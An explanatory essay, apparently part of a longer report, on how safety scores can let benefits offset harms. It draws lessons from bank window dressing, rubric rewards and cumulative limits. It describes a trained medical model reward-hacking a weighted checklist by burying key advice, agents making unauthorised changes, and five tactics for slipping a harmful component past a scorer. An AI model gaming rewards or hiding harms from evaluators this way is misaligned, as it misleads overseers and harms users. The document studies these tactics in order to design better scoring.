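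Comparing countries with different reporting rules helps test whether customers caused the falls. If they did, the rules should make little difference. American banks have to calculate their leverage from daily averages, while banks in some other countries have used the figure on the last day of the quarter. American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt* reports that the Bank for International Settlements found especially pronounced cycles in repo borrowing where banks reported quarter-end figures. According to World Finance's *Foreign banks engaged in window dressing*, a US Office of Financial Research study found that non-American banks with relatively low capital removed an average of $170 billion from one part of the American repo market before each quarter-end.

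Regulators first told banks to stop. The consultancy FedFin points out that international regulators called the practice unacceptable in 2018 and then had to propose extra disclosures, which would have been unnecessary if the warning had worked. Using averages addresses the incentive more directly. Suppose a bank normally has $500 billion of assets and cuts them by $50 billion for the last ten days of a 90-day quarter. The table shows how much smaller the bank appears under three measures, and what happens if it makes the same cut at the end of every month.

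| Measure | Shrinks once a quarter | Shrinks every month |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of the quarter | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Average of three month-ends | $17 billion | $50 billion |
| Daily average | $6 billion | $17 billion |

With a daily average, a bank gets credit only for the days on which it is smaller. In 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed replacing single-day values with averages for several of the figures that determine how much extra capital the largest American banks need.

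In its response, ISDA (2026), the trade association for derivatives dealers, asked for monthly rather than daily averages of the face value of derivatives. Banks periodically cancel contracts that offset each other, and ISDA argued that daily figures would overstate banks' positions by including contracts that build up between cancellations. The objection is reasonable if those contracts carry little risk before they are cancelled, but monthly figures would again give banks specific dates to prepare for.

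Averages also allow a kind of netting, because low-risk days offset high-risk ones. A bank that took very large risks one day a month could still have a modest average, just as a learning agent can offset unsafe episodes with cautious ones. A regulator worried about short bursts of risk would also need the highest daily figure.

### When the net amount is the real exposure

A net figure is sometimes more accurate than a gross one. Suppose a bank owes $100 million to a firm that has just failed, and the firm owes the bank $90 million. If the law enforces their netting agreement, the bank pays only the $10 million difference. Without the agreement, it would have to pay the full $100 million and then wait with the other creditors for its $90 million. If they recovered 30 cents on the dollar, the bank would get $27 million back and lose $63 million. The agreement removes that risk, so a measure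 that ignored it would exaggerate what the bank could lose if the firm failed.

ISDA's *Netting and Offsetting* (2012) argues on these grounds that the American presentation most faithfully shows a bank's solvency and its exposure to credit and liquidity risk. ISDA's members benefit from looking smaller, but the argument about credit risk is sound where courts will enforce the agreement. It is weaker for liquidity, the ability to pay on time. If both firms are healthy and the bank's $100 million is due on Monday while the other firm's $90 million is due on Friday, the bank needs $100 million on Monday. The gross figures show this need for cash before any default, while the net figure describes the bank's loss after one.

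A dispute about JPMorgan involves a similar distinction. In *A former JPMorgan employee has accused the bank…*, McKenna (2025) describes a claim that the bank improperly reported its long and short positions in some securities. A long position gains when the price rises and a short one gains when it falls, so equal positions in the same security can cancel out, but a party on one side of the trade might default. International standards tell the largest banks not to net positions in securities that would probably sell at a steep discount in a crisis. JPMorgan calls the allegation false and says it complies with all capital rules. Another banker claimed that the Federal Reserve had tacitly allowed other American banks to do what JPMorgan is accused of. This is much closer to a netting attack than Repo 105 was, but it remains an allegation.

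### Why harms are harder to net than debts

These rules work partly because money is interchangeable. A dollar a bank owes has the same value as a dollar it is owed. A leaked medical record and a correct medical answer have no common unit of value, so a safety scorer has to decide how many correct answers offset one leak.

A company still can't normally offset what it owes one person against what another person owes it. The equivalent rule for safety would stop a developer from offsetting harm to one group with benefits to another, even if everyone agreed on how to measure both. IAS 32 also requires an enforceable right to offset, which usually comes from a contract or the law. People whose data a model leaks have rarely agreed to accept better medical answers as compensation.

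Many harms, unlike debts, also can't be settled later. A lender is usually no worse off for having made a loan that is repaid in full and on time. But if an AI system gives dangerous advice in March, excellent advice in April doesn't restore the health of someone who followed the earlier advice.

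## Scoring rules compared on the same attacks

Accounting standards, pollution permits and training methods each block some ways of hiding a harm and leave others open. The earlier release makes them easier to compare. Component A does 8 units of harm by leaking private data, while B does 10 units of good by preventing wrong medical answers and works without A, so a good rule should reject A. The developer can try to get A past the scorer in five ways:

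- Bundling: it submits A and B together.
- Old credit: it submits A alone and claims credit for B, which it shipped last year.
- Baseline inflation: it persuades the scorer that people would have lost the 8 units anyway.
- Splitting: it releases A in two steps of 4 units each.
- Late reversal: A does its harm in January, and the developer undoes the visible effects before the scorer looks in December.

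The table shows which attacks each rule catches. The 5-unit limits are arbitrary. Except where a rule differs, the developer supplies the baseline and the scorer measures once, in December.

| Rule | Bundling | Old credit | Baseline inflation | Splitting | Late reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net effect must not be negative | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Separate totals, with at most 5 units of harm per release | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
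| At most 5 units of each kind of harm per release | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Gate: any leak above the baseline fails | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Like-for-like netting: only fewer leaks can cancel leaks | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Net effect, with a baseline that an outsider fixes in advance | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
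| At most 5 units of harm a year across all releases | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Net effect must not be negative at any time | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Component test: no separable part may make things worse | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Splitting defeats only the rules that allow some harm per release. The plain net rule catches it because each half of A still has a negative net effect. The limits on harm catch the bundle and the old credit because they don't count benefits. But they still measure harm against a baseline, so a developer who can inflate the baseline gets past all of these limits.

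Only the outside baseline catches inflation, and only constant measurement catches the late reversal. Neither catches the bundle, so a scorer needs at least three of these rules to catch all five attacks. One combination that works is a yearly limit on harm, measured throughout the year against a baseline set by someone else.

An outside baseline may be wrong, because the outsider usually knows less than the developer, and a wrong baseline may fail a careful developer or pass a careless one. Like-for-like netting still lets a developer offset a leak of one group's data by protecting another group's, unless the rule also requires that the people harmed are the ones who benefit. Like-for-like netting also forbids some good trades, such as a release that prevents a hundred serious medical errors but causes one minor leak.

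### Limits and gates that no benefit can buy back

Separate totals show the bundle as 8 units of harm and 10 of good instead of +2. A decision-maker can still subtract one from the other, but must do so openly. Adding a single limit on total harm stops the developer from using B to excuse A, but the developer can still replace 5 units of unclear wording with 5 units of leaked data. A separate limit for each kind of harm prevents this, since the scorer can allow 5 units of unclear wording but only 1 of leaked data.

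Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm leads to disputes over categories. If each limit is 5 units, the developer can pass by describing A's 8 units of leaks as 4 units of medical leaks and 4 of financial leaks. Narrow categories make this splitting possible, and adding an overall limit reduces the problem. Broad categories let one harm replace another within the same category.

Scoring each area separately can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in ten areas. The six best models all averaged above 83% safe responses, but none gave safe responses to most of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. All six would have failed a rule that required a majority of safe responses in every area.

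A worst-case score may still include an average. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard for the EU's Code of Practice that can score each test item by the model's worst response across several conditions. The dashboard then averages these scores, so good results on some items can still offset a bad result on another.

A gate goes further than a limit because it makes everything else in the score depend on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses one in training. A judge scores each answer on a list of criteria, some of them essential, and the reward is

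reward = m × (weighted sum of the scores)

Here m is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or at least two are only partly met, and otherwise 1. A second gate does the same for faults such as endless repetition. The position of a gate affects whether other scores can offset it. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, breaking a strict criterion gives the agent a penalty score on that dimension only. The method then averages the dimensions, so a good score on another dimension can make up for some of the penalty.

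*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of changing only how the criteria are combined. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions, using a checklist for each question. A language model then scored the answers for coverage, meaning how much of a benchmark's checklist they met, and for appropriateness, using separate criteria written by doctors and not used in training.

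| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a clause that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
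| One overall judgement of the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to write long answers that met many easy criteria and missed or buried the important advice. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. The incentive existed before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, mentioning one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

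This is the closest documented case of netting in the training of language models, since the model replaced an important point with easy ones without being told to. But it left out or buried good advice rather than causing a harm and then compensating for it.

The results support grouping criteria more clearly than they support hard gates. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3), and so did a single overall judgement. None of the alternative rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. In the grouped versions, the model could still earn points in one group to make up for a low score in another, and its answers stayed long.

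A single gate also made learning harder. The training method compares several answers to the same question, and with one group, the answers in about two thirds of these comparisons had identical rewards, which gave the model nothing to learn from. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness in science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing.

Gates are also sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose any leak fails a model, and the grader wrongly reports a leak in 1 of every 10,000 harmless answers. A model that never leaks would still fail a test of 10,000 answers 63% of the time. The scorer can check each reported leak by hand or allow a few, but allowing a few lets developers split a harm across them.

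Researchers who build indices of national wellbeing face the same choice between averages and vetoes. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* compared 17 methods on ten invented countries, each with two environmental and three social indicators. Replacing the average with the minimum changed every country's rank, but by no more than two places. The two rules therefore often give similar rankings, and the choice matters mainly when a country or product has very uneven scores.

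Country C had the worst environmental scores and fairly good social ones. It ranked eighth by average score and tied for last by minimum score, but sixth by two methods that compare countries in pairs and count only which one does better on more indicators. Because these methods ignore the size of differences, a large gain can't make up for a large loss, but C's very poor environmental scores also counted for little.

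Another method gave each country whichever weights made its own score highest. Country I had the worst result on all three social indicators but still shared the top score, because the method could give those indicators no weight. A developer that sets its own exchange rates can likewise choose the ones that most favor it.

The review also warns against removing a country from the ranking when it fails a threshold, since a country that expects to rank badly might fail on purpose. Giving it the lowest score removes that incentive. A safety benchmark could likewise publish a failing grade for a model that misses a threshold instead of leaving it out.

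### What gross scoring costs

All these rules correctly reject A because B works without it. Suppose instead that component C does 100 units of good and 6 of harm, and nobody can get the good without the harm. A limit of 5 units of harm rejects C, and people lose a net benefit of 94 units. The limit would still reject C if it did 1,000 units of good.

A less rigid rule counts each unit of harm more than once. With the penalty that Richens and colleagues proposed, the score is

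benefit − (1 + λ) × harm

With λ = 1, C scores 100 − 12 = +88 and passes, while A and B together score 10 − 16 = −6 and fail. But A would pass if the developer bundled it with something that did 16 units of good. With a larger λ, developers need more good to offset the same harm, but they can still use netting, and more releases like C are rejected.

Gross totals also penalize size. Suppose a chatbot with 1 million users gives dangerous advice 4 times a year, and another with 50 million users does so 10 times. The larger one would fail a limit of 5 cases a year, although it is 20 times safer per user. If everyone switched to the smaller service and its rate stayed the same, there would be 204 cases a year instead of 14. A limit per user would correct for size, but a service could then double its total harm by doubling its users and still pass.

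Strict limits can make an agent too cautious. When researchers told models on SABENCH to ask before certain actions, unauthorised changes fell by more than half, but the models also completed fewer tasks. A gross score leaves out unfinished work, so it would show only the improvement. A scorer who limits harm should therefore still report the benefits, so that people can see how much the limit reduces them and change it if necessary.

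### Limits on every answer, every step and the whole year

*Safe RLHF* (2023) limited average harm because guaranteeing the safety of every possible answer was too difficult. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* compared that approach with a penalty on every answer that exceeds the limit. The table gives results for two small language models, where a cost of zero or less counts as safe.

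| Model and type of limit | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, average | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, each answer | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, average | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, each answer | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

With the average limit, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, but 23% of its answers exceeded the limit. Safe answers were therefore offsetting unsafe ones, which the training results described earlier had left uncertain. In this experiment, both models scored slightly higher on helpfulness with the stricter penalty than with the average limit. GPT-4 judged answers to a partly different set of prompts, which may explain some of the gap between the last two columns. Other researchers had already released the Alpaca model with the average limit, so the two Alpaca models may also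 differ in other ways.

For agents that act over many steps, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a limit on the total cost from a limit on the cost at every step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) explains that with limits at every step, a low cost at one step can't offset an excess at another. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) enforces these limits by limiting the largest violation, because if the largest cost is within the limit, all the others must be too.

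Strict compliance at every step is often impossible. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that when costs are partly random, even a careful action may have some chance of a very high cost. Designers therefore limit the average cost of each step or require compliance with high probability. Limiting the average brings back some netting, because lucky outcomes can offset unlucky ones.

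Limits at every step also don't prevent splitting. Preventing it takes a cumulative limit, and someone has to keep the running total. *SCPO* (2023) gives an example with ten steps and a total limit of 5, in which an agent that can't see its running total has to guess when to stop. The paper adds the total to the information the agent receives. For companies, a regulator would have to add up harm across releases, and across subsidiaries if a developer could divide its releases among them.

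If a cumulative limit is 5 units per calendar year, the developer can avoid it by releasing half of A in December and the other half in January. A limit on total harm in any twelve-month period prevents this. It is still first come, first served, so a developer that used 4 units on a trivial product in March can't release a valuable one that does 2 units of harm in July.

Measuring at random times is cheaper than measuring constantly. If a harm is visible for a fraction f of the period, and the scorer makes n independent random checks, then

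chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A bank that looks safe only for the last ten days of a 90-day quarter has an 89% chance of failing a single random check. A harm that is visible for just three days has a 3% chance of being caught by one check and a 33% chance with twelve. The scorer would need 68 checks to have a 90% chance of catching it. Random checks therefore work well against a developer that cleans up for inspections but poorly against brief harms.

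With frequent measurement, a temporary disruption can also count as a harm, such as when an agent has to take a server offline for two minutes to install a security update. The scorer can exempt planned work, but then has to decide in advance how much disruption the plan may include.

### The component test

The component test compares the full package with the same package without one part. If v is the net effect of a set of parts, then

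contribution of A = v(A and B) − v(B) = 2 − 10 = −8

contribution of B = v(A and B) − v(A) = 2 − (−8) = +10

The test rejects A and accepts B. Unlike a limit on harm, it can also pass C, since nobody can separate C's harm from its benefit. But a developer might exploit this by making B depend on A unnecessarily. A scorer would then see that B fails without A and treat the two as inseparable. To prevent this, the scorer also has to ask whether a reasonable design would need that dependence.

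Drug regulators already use a version of this test for benefits. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025), requires evidence that each drug in a new combination contributes to its effect. Where possible, FDA recommends a trial that compares the combination with each drug alone and with standard care. FDA wants to know what each drug adds because the combination may also cause more side effects, though it covers safety assessment separately.

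The full trial isn't always practical. If one drug does little by itself, giving it alone may deny patients an effective treatment, so the FDA may accept a trial with fewer groups or data from outside the trial. The choice of outcome also matters, because each drug might seem to help when researchers measure tumour shrinkage, even though one of them does nothing for survival or makes it worse. *Stakeholders seek clarity from FDA on cancer drug combo guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that several groups asked the agency for more detail on how it would judge each treatment's contribution.

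AI developers can often run these tests more easily because they can switch off a component and repeat the same tasks. But Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that removing one agent from a team can change what every later agent reads and writes. The rerun then measures those changes as well as the missing agent's own work.

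The test fails when two parts do the same job. Suppose an attack would do 10 units of harm, and either of two filters would block it completely. Removing one makes no difference because the other still works, so each seems worthless. A developer who removed both filters because of these results would let the attack through. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same failure in language models, where removing either of two identical parts has no effect even though the model needs one of them.

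The overlap doesn't have to be perfect. *TempShap* (2026) tested a forecasting model with two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing the copies one at a time revealed only about half of their combined contribution. Without the redundancy, the test gave the same results as a method designed to account for it.

A developer can use redundancy to hide harm. Suppose components A1 and A2 both leak the same data, doing 8 units of harm in total, and the package also contains B. The package scores +2. Removing only A1 or only A2 leaves the score at +2, so neither seems to do any harm and the package passes. Removing both raises the score to +10 and exposes the leak.

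The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids giving redundant parts zero. It averages what each part contributes when added, across all possible orders of adding the parts. With two identical filters, whichever comes first prevents all 10 units of harm and the other prevents none, so each gets 5. In the package with the two leaks, A1 and A2 each get −4. But *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves with a similar example that the Shapley value doesn't show whether parts are redundant. The next table gives three pairs of filters with the same Shapley values.

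| Pair of filters | Extra harm if one is removed | Extra harm if both are removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either blocks the whole attack | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Each blocks a different half | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| They block the attack only together | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The scorer needs to know what happens when one filter fails and when both do. With two components, this takes four runs, including one with neither component. Testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, or 1,024 for ten components, compared with 11 for removing them one at a time. A compromise is to remove components one at a time, then remove groups that seem to do the same job. The scorer could still miss a redundant harm if the developer disguised the similarity between components.

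Jiang and colleagues propose estimating Shapley values from the record of a single run by tracing which agents supplied the information in the final answer. In a medical task with three agents, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every combination and produced similar rankings. The estimate depends on a language model tracing the information correctly, so it is better suited to finding suspicious components than to clearing them.

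### How much credit to give for repair

Credit for repair must be large enough to encourage repair but too small to reward causing the harm first. A simple model gives the range. Suppose the scorer detects every harm and every repair is complete. For each unit of harm, the developer receives a penalty p. If it repairs the harm, it spends k and receives a credit c.

Once the harm has happened, repairing it changes the developer's payoff by c − k, so repair is worthwhile only if

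c > k

Causing a harm and then repairing it gives a total payoff of −p + c − k. Doing this for its own sake pays only if

c > p + k

Any credit between these two values encourages repair without making the whole cycle profitable. But if c is above p, the developer's score improves when it causes and repairs a harm, and only the cost of the repair stops it. A developer that finds a cheaper way to repair, or gets someone else to pay, might then profit. The safer range is

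k < c < p

A credit in this range makes repair worthwhile but still leaves a net penalty for the harm. The table uses a penalty of 10 and a repair cost of 3.

| Credit | Gain from repairing an existing harm | Cost of causing a harm and repairing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 | 12 | −2 |

An end-state score in effect sets the credit equal to the penalty, because a fully repaired harm disappears from the score. The developer loses only the 3 it spends on repair, so a harmful shortcut worth 4 would gain it 1. With a credit of 6, the same shortcut would lose it 3. Larger credits reduce the developer's loss from causing harm, so the scorer should set the credit only slightly above what the developer spends on repair. This is harder when that amount varies, because a low credit leaves the more expensive repairs undone.

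The refrigerant factories received a credit far above p + k, because producing the waste gas carried no penalty and destroying it earned about 39 times what it cost.

If the repair cost k exceeds the penalty p, no credit c satisfies k < c < p. For example, if p is 10 and k is 15, a credit of 9 leaves a net penalty for causing and repairing the harm, but it doesn't cover the repair cost. A credit of 16 covers it, but a developer that causes and repairs a harm then scores 6 points higher than one that did nothing. That developer still loses 9 overall after the repair cost, but anyone who could do the repair for less than 6 would profit from causing the harm.

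The right response depends on whether the penalty is accurate. If 10 is the full value of the harm, a repair that uses 15 worth of resources is wasteful, and compensating the victims may be better. If the penalty is too low, the scorer should raise it. With a penalty of 20, a credit of 16 is back in the safer range. If nobody can repair the harm, credit is irrelevant, and the scorer has to rely on penalties, limits and gates.

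The model also assumes that the scorer sees every harm. Suppose instead that the scorer detects an unreported harm with probability d, and that the developer has to report a harm to get credit for repairing it. Staying silent costs dp on average, while reporting and repairing costs p + k − c. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

c > k + (1 − d)p

With a penalty of 10, a repair cost of 3 and a 50% chance of detection, reporting is worthwhile only if the credit exceeds 8, which is still below the penalty. With a 20% chance of detection, the credit has to exceed 11, which is more than the penalty. The scorer then has to get better at detecting harm before a credit below the penalty can make reporting worthwhile.
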